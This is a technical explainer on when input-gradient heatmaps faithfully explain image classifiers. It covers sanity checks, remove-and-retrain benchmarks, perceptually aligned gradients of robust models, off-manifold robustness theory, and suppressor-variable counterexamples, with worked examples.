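# When input gradients explain an image classifier: off-manifold robustness and discriminative feature attributions

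## What is a gradient explanation, and why was it in doubt?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given image got its label. A gradient explanation is a heatmap over the image that marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the score for one label. It is one of the oldest ways of trying to explain a classifier's output, and one of the quickest to compute. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman applied the technique to deep networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), under the name "saliency map".

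From 2018 onwards, several groups tested whether such heatmaps show what a classifier relies on, and the results were mostly discouraging. Meanwhile, other researchers noticed that classifiers trained to resist small changes in the image produce heatmaps that look sensible to people. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes an explanation for this. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes a way to adapt an existing classifier so that its heatmaps mark only relevant parts of the image.

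### From derivatives to heatmaps

The input gradient of a classifier is the vector of derivatives of a class score with respect to each pixel. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the classifier's cat score is $S(x) = 3x_1 + x_2^2$. The gradient is then $(3,\ 2x_2)$. For the image $(0.5, 0.2)$, the score is 1.54 and the gradient is $(3, 0.4)$. Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, while the same change to the second raises it by about 0.004, so the heatmap shows a bright first pixel and a dim second one. The gradient describes the model only near one image, and for the image $(0.5, 0.9)$ its second entry would be 1.8 instead of 0.4.

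A feature attribution is any explanation that assigns each input feature, here each pixel, an importance for one prediction. Ranking pixels by the size of their derivatives is the simplest kind. On real networks the result usually looks like static, with bright pixels scattered over object and background alike. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two readings of that noise. Perhaps the scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision, in which case the ugly map is the right one. Or perhaps the derivative swings about over distances too small to matter. In support of the latter, they moved an image by an amount no human could see, with the network classifying it correctly all the way, and watched the derivative for a single pixel change significantly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

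$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well, and using more than 50 noisy copies changed little. The researchers judged these results by eye because no ground truth existed.

Saturation is a different weakness. A feature can matter a great deal to the score and still have a derivative near zero, because the score has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), accumulates gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual image:

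$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the two-pixel example with a black baseline, the first pixel gets an attribution of 1.5 and the second gets 0.04. These sum to 1.54, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. The attributions always sum to this difference, a property called completeness.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear function $g(x) = w^\top x$ to the model near the image and report the weights $w$ as importances. The methods differ in how they perturb the image and how they measure the error of the fit. If the perturbation is Gaussian noise and the error is the squared distance between the gradients of the model and of $g$, the best $w$ is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad.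 As the noise shrinks to zero, this average becomes the plain input gradient. Scaling the whole image by a random factor between 0 and 1, instead of adding noise, gives Integrated Gradients. Blanking out pixels and comparing outputs instead of gradients gives LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, which need no gradients. Some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, fall outside this framework.

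Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If no linear function matches the model everywhere, an explanation that fits well over one set of perturbations must fit badly over some other set. The best attribution method therefore depends on which perturbations matter.

Users want an attribution to be faithful, and it is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model uses. The input gradient is an exact derivative, so it correctly measures how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in each pixel. The doubt is whether sensitivity to a pixel shows that the model uses that pixel to tell, for example, cats from dogs.

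### Robust models

Small changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make an ordinary network confidently wrong. A robust model is one whose training keeps its output nearly constant under small changes. The most common recipe is adversarial training, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

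$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

Each training step searches for the change $\delta$ to the image, of size at most $\epsilon$, that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ the most. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image.

Randomized smoothing averages a base network's outputs over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. This takes extra computation but guarantees, up to sampling error, that the predicted label stays the same within a certain distance of the image. Gradient-norm regularization flattens the model around the training images more directly, by adding a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the training loss. Srinivas and colleagues note that using this penalty is equivalent to training on noisy images in the limit of infinitely many noise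 samples.

Making a classifier robust can reduce its ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which one feature agrees with the label 95 percent of the time and many others are each weakly correlated with it. Combining the weak features gives more than 99 percent accuracy, but an adversary can make them all misleading by changing each one slightly. On this task, any classifier with at least 99 percent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 percent accuracy under attack, even with perfect knowledge of the data.

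### The experiments of 2018 to 2021

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a minimal requirement, that a map explaining a model should change when the model does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation and produces crisp maps, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't depend on a model at all. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, although the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The plain gradient passed both tests.

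Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of tasks had confounded the tests and that some of the failures may be artifacts of those tasks. Even if the tests are sound, passing them shows only that the gradient depends on the model, and a map that depends on the model can still mark the wrong pixels.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tests a map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far accuracy falls. The network is retrained after every deletion, a procedure named ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Without retraining, accuracy may fall simply because images with deleted pixels are unlike anything in the training data. When a random 90 percent of pixels were replaced, the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled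 photographs, fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 percent.

Under ROAR, deleting the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation reduced accuracy less than deleting random pixels, on all three datasets. SmoothGrad brought no improvement. Two variants of SmoothGrad, which square the noisy gradients before averaging or take their variance, did much better than random choice.

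Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that processing a map without reference to the model or the data often improves its ROAR score, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. They traced the effect to ROAR giving blurry masks better scores. This weakens the case for the two winning methods, which tended to delete whole objects. It does less to explain the plain gradient's poor score, because randomly chosen pixels are at least as scattered and still did better.

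The most direct evidence came from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, a 2021 NeurIPS paper by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli. Discriminative features carry information about the label. The paper's measure, DiffROAR, trains one network on only the top-ranked pixels of each image and another on only the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. A negative value means that the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy. For standard ResNets, a common type of image network, the value was negative on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever less than 40 percent of the pixels were kept. Standard networks did better on one simpler dataset and about as well as chance on another. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero fairly consistently, and more so with a larger training budget $\epsilon$.

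Since DiffROAR also relies on retraining, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other is a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both labels. Networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

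Their proposed explanation is feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit sits in other images. When they fixed the digit at the top throughout the dataset, the standard networks' gradients marked only the digit. They also proved that, on a simplified version of the data, standard training of a very wide network with one hidden layer can produce a classifier whose gradient is equally large in every block where a signal could appear, regardless of where it is. BlockMNIST is artificial, but it shows that a model can be sensitive to tiny changes in a region even when removing that region entirely does not change its prediction.

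### Changing the gradient without changing the classifier

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a problem that needs no experiment. A network's raw scores are its logits, $f_1, \dots, f_C$, one for each of $C$ labels. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

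Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$. This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit gains the term $\nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

In the two-pixel example, let the cat logit be $3x_1 + x_2^2$ as before and the dog logit $x_1$. At $(0.5, 0.2)$ the logits are 1.54 and 0.5, and the probability of "cat" is about 0.74. Adding $g(x) = 10x_2$ to both logits gives 3.54 and 2.5. The difference is still 1.04 and the probability still 0.74, but the gradient of the cat logit changes from $(3, 0.4)$ to $(3, 10.4)$. The second pixel was negligible in the heatmap and now dominates it, although the classifier behaves identically. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports the same trick on VGG19, an image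 network. Heatmaps from the altered network's logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while heatmaps from its probabilities did not change.

Differentiating the probabilities or the training loss instead removes this freedom, but Srinivas and Fleuret point to another. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 that oscillates 10,000 times faster than an ordinary sine wave to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001, but can change each derivative by as much as 10. The ripple makes the loss very sensitive to tiny changes in the input, which robust training penalises.

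If gradients can be almost anything, it is odd that those of ordinary networks show any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that the logits also act as a rough model of how likely each image is within its class. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to make this model fit the images better or worse. They then generated images by following the gradients and had a separate classifier label them. It recognised the intended class in 59.47 percent of images from the ordinary network, 72.75 percent from the network trained for a better fit and 16.40 percent from the one trained for a worse fit. Gradient-norm regularization, which is not designed to model the images, did best at 80.07 percent, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why.

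### Perceptually aligned gradients

Robust models had already attracted attention for their gradients. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradients of adversarially trained networks and found them "significantly more human-aligned" than the noisy gradients of standard ones. The object's edges and outlines stood out without any smoothing. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used such gradients to generate images. They started from a blurry random seed and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score for a chosen label, which produced a recognisable picture of that class. The same procedure filled in missing regions and turned horses into zebras. Although their ImageNet classifier was only 45 percent accurate, its images scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on one standard measure of quality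 (259.0 against 233.1). They scored much worse on another (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better).

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, named the phenomenon perceptually-aligned gradients (PAGs). They repeated the experiments with randomized smoothing and got similar pictures, so adversarial training could not be the sole cause. With more smoothing noise, the procedure tended to produce one coherent object rather than fragments scattered over the image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that the link also runs the other way, since networks trained to have such gradients became more robust.

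By 2023 the name covered several related observations, which Srinivas and colleagues separate and then treat together:

- The gradients of robust models highlight the parts of an image that matter to people and to the task, and leave out the rest.
- Following those gradients towards a label generates rudimentary images of that class.
- SmoothGrad maps look sharper than plain gradients. They belong on the list because averaging gradients over noisy copies gives the gradient of the smoothed model.

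None of the robust training methods specifies what an image looks like. They aim to make the model insensitive to small changes in every direction alike, yet the sensitivity that remains is shaped like a bird or a dog. The edge-detector comparison showed that a pleasing shape is weak evidence of faithfulness, but on BlockMNIST the robust models' gradients were also correct.

The two 2023 papers come from Himabindu Lakkaraju's AI4LIFE group at Harvard, and Suraj Srinivas, who co-authored the logit-shift result, co-led both. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, co-led by Sebastian Bordt of the University of Tübingen, began as a talk at an ICML 2023 workshop on adversarial machine learning, and the full version was a spotlight poster at NeurIPS that December. It attributes PAGs to a model being less sensitive to changes that make an image less realistic than to changes that keep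 it realistic. The other paper, co-led by Usha Bhalla of Harvard, was a poster at the same conference. It describes Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), which fine-tunes a trained model until erasing the irrelevant parts of an image no longer affects its output.

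## Why would a robust model's gradients look meaningful?

To explain why robust training produces gradients shaped like objects, Srinivas and colleagues distinguish changes that keep an image realistic from changes that don't. They prove one theorem about all differentiable models and another about an ideal classifier. They hypothesize that real robust networks resemble this ideal classifier, and support the hypothesis with informal arguments and experiments.

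### The data manifold

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives several reasons to believe this. Slightly deforming a natural image gives another natural image, generators can produce images from short lists of numbers, and images can be compressed without a noticeable difference. For CIFAR-10, whose images are this size, *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a rough measurement: 98 directions account for 90 percent of the variance, and 216 for 95 percent.

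The tangent space at an image $x$ is the set of directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. On the surface of the Earth, north and east are tangent directions and up is not. The projection matrix $P_x$ keeps the tangent part of any vector, and $P_x^\perp = I - P_x$ keeps the part perpendicular to the tangent space. If the tangent space of a two-pixel image is the first axis, $P_x$ turns $(3, 1)$ into $(3, 0)$ and $P_x^\perp$ turns it into $(0, 1)$.

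Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that a heatmap is easier to understand the more of it lies in the tangent space. They generated 1,024-pixel images of handwritten digits from 10 numbers each, so they could compute the tangent spaces exactly. The tangent part of a classifier's gradient had visible structure, and the rest consisted of scattered spots. Participants in a user study, who didn't know the hypothesis, also judged the tangent parts to be more structured. But even a random tangent direction has structure, and it may not mark anything that matters for the label. Srinivas and colleagues therefore aim for something narrower than the data manifold.

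### Off-manifold robustness and gradient alignment

Let $f$ be the model's output for one class, $u$ random noise, and $u_{\text{off}} = P_x^\perp u$ the part of the noise that leaves the manifold. Under Definition 1 of Srinivas and colleagues, the model is $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u) - f(x))^2} \le \rho_1$$

This ratio compares the effect of the off-manifold noise with the effect of all the noise. Definition 2 concerns the gradient instead. A model has $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients if

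$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho_2$$

At $\rho_2 = 0$, the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space. The two ratios become equal as the size $\sigma$ of Gaussian noise shrinks to zero (Theorem 1).

The proof needs only a first-order expansion. Write $g$ for the gradient $\nabla f(x)$. For tiny noise, $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is approximately $g^\top u$. If every pixel has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top] = \sigma^2 I$, and so

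$$\mathbb{E}\,(g^\top u)^2 = g^\top\, \mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\, g = \sigma^2 \|g\|^2$$

For the off-manifold noise, $g^\top P_x^\perp u$ equals $(P_x^\perp g)^\top u$ because the projection matrix is symmetric. Its expected square is $\sigma^2 \|P_x^\perp g\|^2$. The $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio, leaving $\|P_x^\perp g\|^2 / \|g\|^2$, the quantity in Definition 2.

If the gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the tangent space is the first axis, the gradient's squared length is 10 and its off-manifold part $(0, 1)$ has squared length 1, so the off-manifold share is 1/10. With noise of size 0.01, the expected squared change in the output is 0.001 in total and 0.0001 from the off-manifold noise, which is also a share of 1/10. With larger noise, the two shares are no longer exactly equal, and a step off a strongly curved manifold may land on another part of it. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds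 to be smooth enough for the result to carry over to moderate noise.

Both ratios add up effects over all directions, and most directions leave the manifold. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Srinivas and colleagues use tangent spaces of 128 dimensions out of 3,072, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would have an off-manifold share of about 96 percent. For that share to fall to one half, the squared sensitivity per direction must be 23 times as large along the manifold as away from it.

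Theorem 1 holds for both standard and robust networks, so it cannot by itself explain why their gradients differ. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes to an image, and attributes the fact that their gradients follow the manifold to off-manifold robustness. That explanation also requires a reason why adversarial training would make networks off-manifold robust.

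### Signal, distractor and the ideal classifier

In photographs of cats and dogs on varied backgrounds, replacing grass with sand keeps the image realistic but has no bearing on the label. Srinivas and colleagues separate such changes from relevant ones with a mask $m(x)$, which assigns 1 to some pixels and 0 to the others. Under Definition 3, the pixels with a 0 must together be statistically independent of the label $y$:

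$$p(x \odot (1-m) \mid y) = p(x \odot (1-m))$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $m^*$ is the sparsest one that satisfies this condition, meaning it has the fewest 1s on average. The signal is $x \odot m^*$ and the distractor is $x \odot (1-m^*)$. Applying $m^*$ to the tangent directions gives the signal manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that some datasets have no distractor. In ordinary handwritten digits, the whole digit helps to determine the label and the background is zero. In a dataset that mixes natural photographs with images of deep space, the background also carries information about the class. The signal is then the entire image, so there is no distractor for even a perfect classifier's gradient to exclude. A definition that allowed general subspaces instead of masks might avoid this problem, but Srinivas and colleagues leave it to future work.

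Their ideal classifier is the Bayes-optimal one, which outputs the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each label. Away from the manifold there are no data and hence no true probabilities, so they define the classifier on a slightly noisy version of the data, of the kind that a diffusion model represents. Theorem 2 is that the input gradients of this classifier lie on the signal manifold. The proof starts from Bayes' rule, takes the logarithm and differentiates:

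$$\nabla \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}j)$$

Each term $\nabla \log p(x \mid y{=}j)$ is the score of one class, the direction in which images of that class become more probable fastest. Srinivas and colleagues take these scores to be tangent to the data manifold, which makes their weighted sum tangent too. They then multiply by $1-m^*$ to isolate the distractor part. Because the distractor is independent of the label, they reason, its part of the score is the same vector $d(x)$ for every class. The probabilities sum to 1, so

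$$d(x) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\, d(x) = 0$$

and only the signal part of the gradient remains.

The claim about tangency requires the classes to share one manifold. But *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence that many image datasets lie on several disconnected manifolds, with different classes on different ones. For example, suppose one class lies on the line $x_2 = 1$ and the other on the line $x_2 = -1$, with $x_1$ distributed identically in both, and add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities) are $2x_2/\sigma^2$, and their gradient is $(0,\ 2/\sigma^2)$. The gradient is nonzero only for $x_2$, the pixel that distinguishes the classes, but it is perpendicular to both lines, so its off-manifold share is 100 percent.

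### A distractor that the ideal classifier needs

The claim about the distractor fails in an even simpler case. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $s$ be normally distributed around $y$ with variance 1. Let $d$ be noise that is independent of both. The image has two pixels:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The pixel $x_1$ depends on the label, while $x_2$ is noise independent of it. Among masks that are the same for every image, the sparsest valid one keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, so $x_2$ is the distractor. Under Theorem 2, the gradient at $x_2$ should be zero.

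But subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ removes the noise and recovers $s$ exactly. The optimal log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p(y{=}1 \mid x)}{p(y{=}{-}1 \mid x)} = -\frac{(s-1)^2}{2} + \frac{(s+1)^2}{2} = 2s = 2(x_1 - x_2)$$

Their gradient is $(2, -2)$, and a heatmap of its size marks the two pixels equally.

To find the step that fails, write $p_d$ for the density of the noise and differentiate the log density of one class with respect to $x_2$:

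$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2} \log p(x \mid y) = x_1 - x_2 - y + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\log p_d(x_2)$$

The label $y$ appears on the right-hand side, so the distractor part of the score differs between classes and the terms do not cancel. Alone, $x_2$ carries no information about the label, but it does once $x_1$ is known. Suppose $d$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Among images with $x_1 = 2$, the average of $x_2$ is 0.5 when the label is 1 and 1.5 when it is $-1$.

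The proof goes through if the distractor is independent of the label given the signal. Write $x_S$ for the signal pixels and $x_D$ for the distractor pixels of a fixed mask. Then

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(x_S \mid y) + \log p(x_D \mid x_S, y)$$

The first term does not involve $x_D$. Under the new condition the second term does not involve $y$, so its derivative with respect to $x_D$ is the same for every class and cancels. With this change to Definition 3, however, $x_2$ counts as signal, because "signal" now means whatever the optimal classifier needs, including pixels that carry no information about the label on their own. DiET, the method in the other 2023 paper, also uses a stricter definition of the signal.

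Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) suggests that background pixels in a photograph could be suppressors, because they reveal the lighting and a model could use them to correct the brightness of the object. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a general version of the two-pixel problem with correlated Gaussian noise. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the optimal weights are in the ratio $1 : -c s_1/s_2$, so the suppressor can have the larger weight. In the example above, if $x_2$ recorded the noise at a third of its strength, the gradient would be $(2, -6)$.

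In Wilming and colleagues' analysis, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP also gave the suppressor $x_2$ a nonzero importance, as did pixel flipping, which measures how much worse the predictions become when a feature is removed. These results don't make the gradient unfaithful, because the optimal classifier uses $x_2$, but we can't infer from the heatmap that $x_2$ carries information about the label.

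Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues had already drawn this lesson from nearly the same example in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017). Their data were the label times the direction $(1, 0)$ plus noise times the direction $(1, 1)$, and the optimal weights were $(1, -1)$. To cancel the noise, the weights must be perpendicular to its direction. If that direction rotates, the weights rotate with it, but changing the signal's direction affects only their sign and size. They distinguish the filter, which is the weights that extract the label and is what a gradient shows, from the pattern, which is the direction in which the data vary with the label. Their method PatternNet estimates a pattern for each neuron from the neuron's covariance with the data and uses these patterns in place of the weights. In the two-pixel example, the covariance of $x_1 - x_2$ with the two pixels is $(2, 0)$,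 which correctly leaves out $x_2$.

The problem also occurs in nonlinear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ equals $s_1 s_2$, so its sign is always the correct label. Its gradient, written in terms of the hidden variables, is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. For $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -2$, this is $(-2, 1, 3)$, and the largest entry is for the suppressor, $x_3$.

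The proposed remedy, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model with weights $w$ around one input, as LIME does. It then computes how each feature varies with that model's output across nearby training examples. In the three-feature example, the covariance of $x_3$ with this output is proportional to $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, which is always zero. But this derivation uses the covariances of the whole population. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples are spread almost equally in all directions, so the result returns to $w$, including its weight on the suppressor.

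On synthetic images of simple shapes, PatternLocal was clearly the best method in most of the nonlinear tasks. But on brain scans with artificial lesions, its average error over the whole map was 0.166, higher than the 0.101 for Integrated Gradients and the 0.131 for a simple edge detector. PatternLocal also requires training images in which the same features appear in the same places, which is common in medical imaging but not in everyday photographs.

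### From the ideal classifier to robust networks

Srinivas and colleagues add two hypotheses to connect the theorems to the gradients that people see. Hypothesis 1 is that a classifier's gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. This is a claim about human perception, so mathematics alone cannot settle it. It is also least informative when there is no distractor, because a gradient can then mark the entire image and still lie on the signal manifold. Hypothesis 2 is that robust models are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold, and the researchers offer two arguments for it.

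One argument concerns what robustness costs. Gradient-norm regularization adds a penalty $\lambda\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ to the training loss $\ell$. Because the tangent and off-manifold parts of the gradient are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up, and the objective splits:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$$

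The loss depends only on the model's outputs at real images. The model can tell those images apart only if its output changes along the manifold, so shrinking the on-manifold gradient eventually raises the loss. Shrinking the off-manifold gradient does not, so training should flatten the model in off-manifold directions first. If this is right, on-manifold robustness, unlike off-manifold robustness, should come with lower accuracy. The experiments test this prediction.

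This reasoning assumes that a network can adjust its on-manifold and off-manifold behaviour separately, although the same weights determine both. It also concerns the data manifold, and Srinivas and colleagues note that it may not be exact when the signal manifold is smaller. The argument extends to the signal manifold if the distractor is independent of the label given the signal, because flattening the model along the distractor then doesn't worsen its predictions either. If the distractor is a suppressor, flattening the model along it does worsen them.

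The other argument is a proof for linear models. The gradient of $f(x) = w^\top x$ is $w$, so penalising the gradient is the same as weight decay, the standard penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the weights. If the data lie in a linear subspace, $w$ splits into a part inside it and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no effect on the output for any training example but adds to the penalty, so the optimal $w$ has no such part. Off-manifold changes to the input then have no effect on the model's output.

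Srinivas and colleagues extend this to distractors by arguing that any input uncorrelated with the label must get a weight of zero. The suppressor $x_2$ is a counterexample. In the two-pixel problem with noise of variance 1, the least-squares weights are $(0.5, -0.5)$, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Forcing the weight of $x_2$ to zero raises the error to 0.67. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the weights are proportional to $(1+\lambda,\ -1)$. A stronger penalty therefore moves the gradient towards the signal but lowers accuracy, from 84 percent without a penalty to 81 percent at $\lambda = 1$ and towards 76 percent as $\lambda$ grows.

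For nonlinear networks, Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous account of why off-manifold robustness emerges from robust training. They suspect that their argument about costs could become a proof under simplifying assumptions about the model. Melamed and colleagues proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data in a linear subspace, with only the first layer's weights changing. Every training update to those weights is a combination of training examples, so their components perpendicular to the data keep their random initial values. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden neurons are active at an input, and $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are perpendicular to the data, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ the off-manifold gradient has length at least

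$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the neurons active and 90 percent of the dimensions off the manifold, this is about 0.47, so standard training leaves a substantial off-manifold gradient. Using smaller initial weights or a large enough weight penalty reduces it, consistent with the argument for linear models. The problem is still open for curved manifolds.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a reason for caution about Hypothesis 2. It compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. The overlap was at chance level for standard networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones. This evidence is indirect because a network's gradients at real images could follow the manifold even if the network also confidently classifies many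 inputs far from it.

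## Do trained networks behave as the theory says?

Bordt and colleagues measured how much of a heatmap lies in the tangent space. Srinivas and colleagues perturbed images along and away from the manifold, measured how much the output changed, and compared the networks' gradients with the score of an image generator. Both groups found that robust training moves gradients towards the manifold. How far it moves them is harder to establish, because several of the measurements differ from the quantities in the theorems.

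### The fraction in the tangent space

For an attribution $E$ at an image $x$, Bordt and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\|P_x E\|}{\|E\|}$$

This fraction is 1 if the attribution lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. With $k$ manifold dimensions and $d$ pixel values, a random vector has a fraction of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. MNIST32, the paper's set of generated digits, has 10 manifold dimensions and 1,024 pixels, so the random baseline is about 0.1. The off-manifold share in Definition 2 is one minus the square of this fraction, or about 99 percent for a random vector on MNIST32.

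The experiments used six datasets, including CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Small generators produce poor photographs, so for these datasets the researchers passed real images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt images became the new dataset, and the derivatives of the rebuilding step gave the tangent directions.

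On every dataset, the average fraction for the plain gradient was above the random baseline but below the averages for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Adversarial training raised the gradient's fraction on all four datasets where the researchers compared it with standard training. On MNIST32 the fraction rose from 0.31 to 0.68, so about 54 percent of the gradient's squared length was still off the manifold, compared with about 90 percent for the standard network.

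Thirty students, most with no experience of machine learning, then compared pairs of maps and could also call a pair similar:

| Comparison | Decisions | Chose the map with the larger fraction | Chose the other map | Average fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent part or perpendicular part (MNIST32): which is more structured? | 600 | 580 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Two attributions for the same digit (MNIST32): which is more structured? | 600 | 315 | 143 | 0.38 and 0.32 |
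| Input × Gradient or plain gradient (CIFAR-10): which better highlights the object? | 300 | 217 | 36 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Only the CIFAR-10 comparison is about highlighting the object, and it is confounded because multiplying by the pixel values copies some of the image into the map. This could make the object more visible regardless of what the classifier does.

An attribution map can also align with the manifold without explaining the classifier. On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues ranked pixels by how much of each pixel's direction lies in the manifold's tangent space, without using the classifier. This ranking beat every explanation method tested under ROAR, the delete-and-retrain test. They conclude that alignment with the manifold is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

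High accuracy does not guarantee alignment either. At the start of training on MNIST32, the fraction of the gradient in the tangent space was at chance level. It rose quickly, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoided this decline. The researchers also proved that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that lie in the tangent space for nearly half of the data and are perpendicular to it for nearly half.

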